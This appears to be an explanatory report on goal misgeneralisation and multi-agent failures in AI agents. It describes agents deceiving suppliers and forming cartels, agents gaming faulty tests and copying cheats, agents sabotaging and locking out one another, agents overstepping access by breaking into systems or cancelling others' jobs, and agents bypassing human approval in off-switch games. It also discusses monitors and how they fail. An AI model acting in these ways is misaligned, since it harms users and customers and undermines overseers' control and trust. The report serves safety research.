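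Two accounts of Opus 4.7's training could explain its dishonesty. In the first, training rewarded profit whether or not the model lied, so the reward was misspecified. In the second, training rewarded profitable and honest trading, but nearly all the agents the model met were trying to cheat it. A model that learned to outwit the other side would then have received almost as much reward as one that learned to protect the business from cheats, though the two would treat an honest supplier differently. Only the second account describes goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic has said what the training was for but not how it scored the model, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

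Imperfect enforcement could also explain why a model commits some offences and avoids others. Suppose a lie gains $20 and training deducts $100 whenever a grader notices one. If the grader notices half of all frauds but only one bluff in ten, fraud loses $30 on average and bluffing gains $10, so training would remove the fraud and reinforce the bluffing.

Fable 5 behaved similarly. It falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it formed cartels, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculate that what it refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect it, and they caution against reading too much into one evaluation. If they are right, the fault lay in the reward, which failed to penalise the bluffs. Anderson warns that adding another automated grader would not solve this, since models would still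 be under pressure to misbehave more subtly.

Good conduct can also come from different goals. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical options, it seemed to Andon Labs to be worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent whose goal is to trade honestly and one whose goal is to avoid penalties behave alike while penalties seem likely, but they would behave differently in a market they believed nobody was watching.

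Later models give reason to doubt that removing one kind of training solved the problem. Fable 5, which followed Opus 4.8 by less than two weeks, again negotiated deceptively and tried to dominate rivals. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This comparison is weak because there were so few runs. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would still arise about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, though a larger share of its emails also involved coordination.

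TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. But misconduct and success do not always go together, as Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is therefore good evidence that training in business and in resisting adversaries can make a model less honest, mainly because Anthropic investigated the cause and acted on what it found. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them does not measure the size of the effect. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model identically, except that only one gets the business tasks, and then have both deal with honest partners.

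These agents also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs observed models justifying misconduct on the grounds that no real person would suffer. The simulations cannot rule out the possibility that a model might lie to simulated suppliers, as people bluff at poker, but deal honestly with real ones.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou fine-tuned small open-weight language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. They controlled the training, which outsiders cannot do with Claude. The models wrote competing messages, audience members chose between them, and training reinforced the messages that won.

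The models became more persuasive and less truthful, even though the researchers had instructed them to stay truthful. In the paper's headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the 188.6% could be a rise from 2% of posts to about 5.8%.

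The deceptive messages score well on the original training reward, which points to misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues' test. They score well because training reinforced whatever the audience preferred, including messages that won because they were false. The result can still look like goal misgeneralisation because the designers had asked for honest persuasion.

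Researchers could test for goal misgeneralisation by repeating the experiment with every false message removed from the training data, so that the models learned only from honest successes. If deception still increased when the models faced new audiences, they would have learned to please the audience instead of to persuade it honestly, even though training had never rewarded a lie.

### From trained games to new ones

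Simple games make it easier to identify what models learned in training and what changed afterwards. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested whether language models could learn to cooperate by playing a series of games. Each group had four players, drawn at random from Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. After each game, a more advanced model, Claude Opus 4.1, read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the players' prompts for the next game.

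The final game lasted ten rounds. In each round, the four players decided how much to contribute to a common pot, which grew by 60% before being shared equally among them. A contributed token therefore returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so its owner lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. Players could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent took three from the victim.

Groups that went straight to the final game averaged 211.7 tokens per player. Groups that first played a short version of it averaged 199.0. Groups that played the full series, which began with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, averaged 153.6, or 27.4% less than with no earlier games. Groups that played the same series in random order averaged 182.0.

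The lessons lowered the agents' payoffs. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the full series of games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, the average payoff rose to 251.1, higher than with no earlier games. They judged that 62% of the reasoning records showed "learned pessimism" with the original lessons, compared with under 5% with the generic advice. One agent, for example, decided to defect from the first round because mutual defection had prevailed in an earlier game. It is less clear how this pessimism lowered payoffs, since the paper reports a cooperation rate of 0% with both the original lessons and the generic advice.

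This kind of pessimism is not goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' error was in their beliefs rather than their goals. The experiment also left the models' weights unchanged, and the advice that misled them was in their prompts. The study does show how easily a correct lesson about short games can become a harmful expectation in longer ones. Madmoun and Lahlou note that a series beginning with games that reward cooperation might have had a different effect, and that fine-tuning the models has not yet been tried.

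In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards that represented moral principles. A utilitarian reward was the total payoff of both players. A deontological reward penalised defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games.

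That is encouraging, but transfer of behaviour does not always mean transfer of the intended goal. In the original lake game, for example, restraint always raises the total, so an agent rewarded for the total could learn either "maximise the joint payoff" or simply "restrain". Now imagine a lake on which the best arrangement is for one boat to fish while the other stays in port:

- if both restrain, each gets 3, for a total of 6;
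- if one fishes and the other restrains, they get 6 and 2, for a total of 8;
- if both fish, each gets 0.

In this game, two agents that had only learned to hold back would collect 6, while two that aimed for the highest total would take turns and collect 8. New games cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent if the most cooperative-looking action is also the best for the group.

Madmoun and Lahlou let players exchange one-word messages in the ten-round game, where the pot grew by 60%. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5, because players that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot quadrupled instead, messages raised both contributions and payoffs. A developer who measured only contributions would have counted the messages as a success in both cases.

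### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Trained habits can also cause conflict when nobody has told the agents to compete. Anthropic ran an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared machine running a Python program, and asked each copy to convert the program to a different language. The copies did not know about one another at first, and only one language could prevail. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

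Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and a turf war followed. The agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own work to protect it. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict.
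- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 makes its agents look more peaceful than they were. In some episodes, one agent won by force, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out tasks and skill at coordinating do not necessarily go together, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

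Agents that agreed to a truce could also fail their users. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. In one contest, the agent converting the program to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other agents abandoned their users' instructions. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide, which is probably what all three users would have wanted.

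### A literal instruction or a learned goal?

Anthropic attributes the conflict to agents that follow instructions literally, at the expense of everything else their users care about. For example, someone who asks for a program in a new language also wants the shared machine to keep working, but may not think to mention it.

This omission can reverse an agent's decision about whether to fight. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points, a fight does 12 points of damage to everyone's work, and each of the three agents is equally likely to win. An agent that counts only its task expects 3.3 points from fighting and none from standing down, so it fights. If it also counts the damage, it expects −8.7 points from fighting, so it stands down or looks for a compromise.

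Mistaken beliefs also explain part of the behaviour. The agents took one another for saboteurs, and even an agent that wanted exactly what the user wanted might defend the work against a saboteur. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents stopped fighting once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions. But at least one agent, Mythos Preview, had considered this possibility and was still contemplating force. It reasoned that revoking the others' access might harm "real colleagues", and weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight.

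A learned goal could also explain the turf war. An agent that trains mostly on solitary tasks meets obstacles such as bugs, missing files and stalled programs. Removing them is nearly always right, so "finish the task by removing whatever blocks it" earns about the same reward as "finish the task in a way the user would endorse". The two goals lead to different behaviour when the obstacle is a colleague's program. If the training signal had rewarded only legitimate ways of finishing, the turf war would be goal misgeneralisation in the form of reading instructions literally. Anderson similarly expects more aggressive reinforcement learning to make agents overeager, so that subtle mistakes lead to surprising conflicts even where people want cooperation.

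The experiment does not establish which of these explanations is correct. Older and newer models received the same tasks but ended them differently, which is evidence against the instructions being the only cause. The difference could still come from the newer models understanding other agents better, rather than from their having a better goal. Anthropic lists this understanding first among the things the older models may have lacked.

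Two changes to the prompt would help separate the explanations. If telling the agents that the others were colleagues with conflicting tasks ended the sabotage, false beliefs would be the likely cause. If only an explicit request to keep the machine usable for everyone ended it, the agents had probably read their instructions too narrowly. If the sabotage continued despite both changes, that would be much stronger evidence that finishing the task had become a goal in itself.

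### Can a model without stable goals misgeneralise?

One objection to all of these studies is that language models may have no stable goals to misgeneralise, because the same model plays the same game differently when someone rewords it. In 2023, for instance, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari found that GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story used to present a game.

Among newer models, Opus 4.8 once joined a cartel and another time declined because it thought collusion was probably against the rules. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". On this view, the agents continue whichever pattern the latest text suggests rather than pursuing profit, honesty or any other goal.

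The objection is right about one familiar picture of a dangerous AI, a system that secretly pursues the same unwanted goal everywhere. Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated investigations of Opus 4.8 and found no sign that the model pursued a coherent, dangerous goal across contexts.

But Anderson argues that a goal active only in some contexts can still be dangerous if it is strong enough while active, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a test. Evidence that an agent has no goal common to all contexts is therefore not enough to show that it is safe. For example, an agent that seeks profit by any means only when it believes it is in a commercial contest could cheat every supplier it deals with and still be scrupulous in every other conversation.

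The definition of goal misgeneralisation fits this case because it concerns what the agent competently pursues in the new situation and doesn't require it to have the same goal elsewhere. The CoinRun agent, for example, had no goals outside CoinRun. Conditional goals bring back the problem of made-to-measure rewards, since one could invent a separate goal for every prompt. A conditional goal must therefore also predict behaviour in contexts that weren't used to infer it. "Seeks profit at others' expense in simulated businesses" passes a modest version of this test for Fable 5, which formed cartels both in the Arena and in Andon Labs' other business simulations.

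Instability also seems to be declining. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview behave more consistently than less capable Claude models across differently worded versions of the same situation, and that their actions more closely match the views they express. If that trend continues, the objection will apply to fewer models, and whatever goals models acquire in training, intended or not, will become more stable.

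## How a few wrong goals change what everyone gets

An agent with a wrong goal can harm its co-players directly, and it can also change what they do. Their responses may do far more damage than the agent's own actions, even if every co-player has the goal its designers intended. In other games, their responses cancel the damage the agent does.

### A stag hunt with a few defectors

Suppose agents in a large group meet in random pairs to play the stag hunt described earlier. Hunting the stag counts as cooperating, and hunting a hare counts as defecting. The table gives the agent's own payoff.

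| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 | −4 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

In a stag hunt, unlike in the lake game, an agent gains nothing by defecting on a partner that cooperates. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), agents there defect out of fear that the partner won't cooperate, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they also defect out of greed.

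Now suppose that a share m of the agents always defects. They might have trained only with partners that never hunted stag, so that "catch hares" earned the same reward as "get the highest payoff". Among cooperators, such an agent competently catches its hare and gets 3 when it could have had 4, which is goal misgeneralisation. The other agents want the highest payoff for themselves, as intended, and they know m. As long as the others cooperate, each of them can expect:

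- 4(1 − m) − 4m = 4 − 8m from cooperating;
- 3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m from defecting.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only while m is at most one sixth. When m is exactly one sixth, the average payoff is about 2.7. Just above that, the other agents do better by defecting too, and everyone gets 1.

In a group of 1,000, the 166th defector lowers the group's total payoff by about 7 points, but the 167th lowers it by about 1,670, because the 833 agents with the intended goal then stop cooperating. Correcting the 167 faulty agents afterwards might not help. When everyone defects, an agent that cooperates alone gets −4, so mutual defection is an equilibrium even if no agent has a wrong goal. An agent would benefit from cooperating only if it expected at least five in six of its partners to cooperate.

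The threshold depends heavily on the payoff to an agent that hunts stag when its partner does not. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) uses the same payoffs except that this one is −10, which lowers the threshold from one sixth to one twelfth. If it were 0, the threshold would be one half.

This calculation assumes that agents know how common defectors are and can't choose their partners. Experiments suggest that these assumptions aren't the only reason for the fragility. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents learning a stag hunt on a small grid came to hunt stag together if they had little aversion to risk, but settled for hares if they were highly risk-averse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in three other social dilemmas, welfare collapsed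 for every language model tested as the share of selfish agents grew, though the speed and size of the fall varied by model. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share of committed agents needed to move a population from one convention to another depended on which two conventions were competing.

### Responses that contain a wrong goal

In a stag hunt, the best reply to more defection is to defect as well. Economists call actions strategic complements if they become more attractive as other players do more of them, and strategic substitutes if they become less attractive. With substitutes, the other players' responses offset part of the original change, as when the rival in the two-firm market cut its output from 4 units to 3.

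Other agents can sometimes offset all the harm from a few agents' wrong goals. Suppose that 100 self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road, and that a trip on either road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it. If every car wants the fastest trip, they split evenly and every trip takes 50 minutes. Now suppose that 30 of the cars have learned to take the motorway regardless of traffic, because it was always faster in training. Of the other 70, 20 then take the motorway and 50 take the coast road, so every trip still takes 50 minutes. The wrong goal lengthens the average trip only when more than half the cars have it. If 70 cars have it, the average trip takes 58 minutes. The drawback is that someone monitoring travel times wouldn't notice the fault until it was widespread.

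Research on people supports the distinction. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, conclude from a range of evidence that a little irrationality can move a group far from the rational outcome when actions are complements. When actions are substitutes, a minority of rational players may be enough to produce that outcome. Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, found that prices reached a new equilibrium extremely quickly under substitutes and very slowly under complements. Both papers concern human mistakes, so applying them to AI agents with wrong goals is an inference, but the logic of best replies is the same in both cases.

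Institutions can limit the harm from a wrong goal, even in a stag hunt. Insurance that changed a lone hunter's payoff from −4 to 0 would raise the threshold from one sixth to one half. Reputation could remove the threshold. If agents could recognise habitual defectors and defected only against them, cooperators would keep cooperating with one another however many defectors there were. With one sixth defecting, each cooperator would expect a payoff of 3.5 instead of about 2.7. AI agents mostly lack such protection so far. Anthropic observes that people rely on markets, courts and reputation to limit misplaced trust, whereas agents enter a market with no reputation to lose.

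Some departures from self-interest also let a group keep cooperating with more defectors in it. Suppose the agents who don't always defect value a point for their partner a quarter as much as a point for themselves. They then keep cooperating until defectors make up 40% of the group. With 25% defecting, they get 2 points each on average, while purely self-interested agents in the same position would all defect and get 1. If the designers had wanted each agent to maximise its own payoff and had rewarded exactly that, this generosity would be a wrong goal, yet it would double those agents' payoff.

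### Delegation games

The examples so far count the agents' own payoffs, but people care about how well the agents serve them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models situations in which each person, called a principal, hands over all decisions to one agent. The agents then play a game in which every outcome has a payoff for each agent and a possibly different payoff for each principal. The model separates losses caused by differences between agents' goals and their principals' goals from losses caused by poor cooperation among agents.

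In the example Sourbut and colleagues use, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beachfront road.

| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Payoffs to the cars | Payoffs to the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car gets more points on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and their passengers get 2 and 3 points. If car 1 had its passenger's preferences, it would take the beachfront road, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. Car 1's wrong goal leaves its own passenger worse off by 2 points and the other by 3.

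Better cooperation between the cars would not reliably fix this. Taking different roads raises the cars' combined payoff from 6 to 8, but they have no joint reason to prefer one split to the other. If car 2 takes the beachfront road, the passengers get only 3 each.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment (IA)** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
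- **Individual capability (IC)** is how close an agent comes to its best response, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment (CA)** is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability (CC)** is how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the highest average payoff available to them, whether through communication, commitments, norms or anything else.

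With the scaling from the paper's experiments, individual alignment is about 0.24 for car 1 and 0.90 for car 2. Both cars play best responses, so each has an individual capability of 1. Their collective capability is 0 because they get no more than they do in the game's only equilibrium.

The main theorem limits the principals' loss L, which is the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get. For n principals,

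L ≤ (4K/n) × Σ M<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>) + r × [(w<sub>0</sub> − w<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − CC)(w<sub>max</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)] + Q

The sum accounts for the effect of wrong goals. M<sub>i</sub> is how much principal i's payoff varies between outcomes, so misalignment matters more where a principal has more at stake, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. The terms in square brackets account for the agents' own failings. w<sub>max</sub> is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w<sub>0</sub> is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and w<sub>ε</sub> is the worst average they might get if each falls short of its best response by as much as its individual capability allows. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. Q is a correction that disappears if the conversion is the same for every pair of agent and principal,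 or if all the agents have identical preferences.

Collective alignment separately limits the gap between the best achievable average and an ideal in which every player gets its favourite outcome at once. For example, two cars that would each do best on an empty motorway can't both have one, however well they cooperate.

The bound can be very loose. For the two cars, the actual loss is 2.5, but the bound is about 3.9 at its tightest. That exceeds the largest possible loss, 3.5, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The theorem is more useful for showing that no single remedy is enough. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal, yet the only equilibrium gives the principals almost none of what they could have had. They also prove that small individual errors can compound until a group falls from its ideal outcome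 almost to its worst.

In simulations of small random games, principals' payoffs rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues attribute this difference to the ease of coordinating in small games. They found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, but their method assumes data on both the agents' and the principals' payoffs. A trained agent's payoffs are its goal, which its behaviour in training often doesn't reveal.

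### Intended goals and bad outcomes

In Anthropic's experiment, Claude agents fixed prices even without a private channel, and in doing so they were serving the goal they had been given. Repeated play makes such collusion profitable. Suppose n sellers with equal costs split the profit from a high price equally. If one undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit once, and nobody makes any profit afterwards. Keeping the price high is then at least as profitable as undercutting whenever the probability of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. One of the agents gave much the same reason in the first round, writing that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

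In delegation-game terms, these agents were well aligned with their principals and cooperated well. The customers were worse off, but the theorem does not cover them because they are not principals.

Users can lose out too, even when their agents have good goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

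The goals did differ between these arrangements, since the single agent had to balance everyone's requests and each separate agent had only one. But there were other causes too. As teams using GPT-5.6-sol grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In group food orders and bookings, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the relevant request, but often ordered before the message reached its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages but did not change the agents' goals. With Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

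A good group result can also hide conduct that users would object to. In the computing test, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario.

### Teams that check less

Agents working in a team can neglect a goal that they would pursue alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent wrote the program, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders running the same model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

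The agents could not both treat nearly every patient with sepsis and keep costs down. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would cost $1,445 per patient even if everyone else was discharged. The program an agent wrote therefore showed how it traded lives against money. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have a wider gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

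Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix it if they did. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repair, the gap was only 4 points, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it.

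That figure may be too high because the Claude model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points, and adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points. The agents could evidently still pursue safety in a team, since changing one role helped so much. Goal misgeneralisation remains a possible explanation, because if these models had nearly always been responsible for whole tasks in training, "finish my part well" would have earned almost the same reward as "make the result safe". But the agents may also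 have kept to their own parts because they reasonably read the manager's instructions that way, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, a standard model of corrigibility, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person will probably stop a harmful action.

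*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that two agents that would each wait if alone may both refuse to wait when together. In the paper's example, each agent controls one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to make a profit of 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with wide uncertainty. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. A manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes mistakes. The table shows what each agent expects the firm to earn, with agent 1's figure first.

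| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If one agent scraps its campaign, the other prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if one launches or waits, the other does better to launch, so the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch, bypassing the manager. Each launches because the manager might run only the other campaign if it waited.

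Both agents share the manager's goal of making the firm profitable, so the failure comes from their conflicting beliefs and not from a wrong goal. The paper's formulas imply that the failure isn't limited to this example, where each agent alone prefers waiting by only 0.01. If each agent expects an equal loss from the other's campaign, launching together remains an equilibrium for any expected profit between 0.3 and 0.5, even though each agent would wait if it were alone. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the profits of the two campaigns add up, since the value of one campaign then doesn't depend on the other.

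A wrong goal could set off the same kind of failure. In another example by Agrawal and colleagues, two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one system waits, its nation gets 2. Suppose one system had misgeneralised and always acted without approval. A rival that knew this would get 3 by acting and 2 by waiting, so it would bypass its own overseers even though it had the intended goal.

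Other assumptions give more encouraging results. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, show that in particular two-agent games, designers can induce corrigibility by making the agents suitably uncertain about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. In the advertising example, the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that if one agent moved first, it could signal its willingness to wait, though an agent might also misrepresent its intentions.

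## Copies of one model going wrong together

A single faulty agent rarely pushes a group past a threshold like the one in the stag hunt, so it matters whether agents go wrong one at a time or all at once. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, ten or more agents fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If they are perfectly correlated, all 100 fail together about once in 100 days. Both cases average one failure a day, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the difference.

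Correlation between failures matters even when it is imperfect. Suppose that on 2% of days something gives each of 100 agents a 50% chance of failing, and that no agent fails on other days. Each agent fails on 1% of days overall, but on 2% of days about 50 of them fail together.

Correlated errors also weaken checks. If an agent and its checker each miss 1% of problems, and their errors are independent, both miss the same problem once in 10,000 cases. If the checker is a copy of the agent, both could miss it as often as once in 100. Anderson therefore argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families.

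### Shared weights, contexts and influences

Correlated failure means that many agents go wrong at once because they share a model, a context or an influence. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so every copy has any proxy goal the model learned in training.

Copies with the same wrong goal don't have to fail at the same time. If 100 copies of the CoinRun agent played separate levels with the coin in random places, each would miss the coin only on levels where it happened to be off the agent's route. They would fail together if someone moved the coin off the route in every level at once. Deployed agents can meet a distinguishing situation together because many of them work in the same company codebase or read the same popular website. Anderson warns that one feature of such a shared environment could set off the same misconduct in every agent that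 encounters it.

Agents can also influence one another directly by reading each other's messages and work. This can correlate their behaviour even when they run on different models.

### How alike copies are

Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", because they often act alike where people would do many different things. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which renders realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

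Similarity causes problems when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent may have been pursuing exactly the goal it was given, as on the overfished lake, so their requests are not evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

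In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Defecting together is self-defeating. In the lake game, an agent that overfishes while its partner holds back gets 5, but if both have planned to overfish in the same season, each gets 1.

These examples come from particular runs and are not evidence of how often copies behave this way. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. It still expects them to act much more alike than people do in the same situation.

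### When likeness helps cooperation

In principle, likeness could rescue cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability that the co-player makes the same choice as the agent. On the lake, the agent can then expect:

- 3q from restraining;
- q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from overfishing.

Restraint has the higher expected score if q, the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent facing an exact copy would in effect be choosing between 3 points each for restraint and 1 point each for overfishing. Critics object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice. Overfishing earns 2 points more than restraint if the copy shows restraint, and 1 point more if the copy overfishes. Anthropic's agents ended up defecting together, so their similarity made their choices match but did not make them cooperate.

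Similarity between agents helps more reliably when they all need to do the same thing. In the ambulance test described earlier, models trained on different countries' driving rules failed to clear a path far more often than models without that training. Similarity is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. Two cars that always make the same choice will never split between two roads, while two that each toss a coin will split half the time.

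Copies can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic suggests that competition can disappear when agents all act alike, and cites its price-fixing Claude agents. It did not compare them with a mixed group, so the experiment does not show how much their similarity contributed. Similarity may matter, since GPT-5.5 never accepted the price-fixing that Claude Fable 5 proposed in the Arena runs described earlier.

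### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on influence between agents. It covers 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

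Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when it was left out.

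Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated as well. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and many did cite the acceptance in their reasoning. Or they may learn a method that works, which they could not learn from an honest submission. The first explanation fits the strong effect of the labels, but it does not easily explain why 68% copied a cheat that had earned its author a penalty. The second fits that result better, and it also fits the finding that showing lone agents a working cheat, with no author or label, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

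Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. That gap probably overstates the neighbours' influence, because agents in the same part of a network also see many of the same honest failures. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater.

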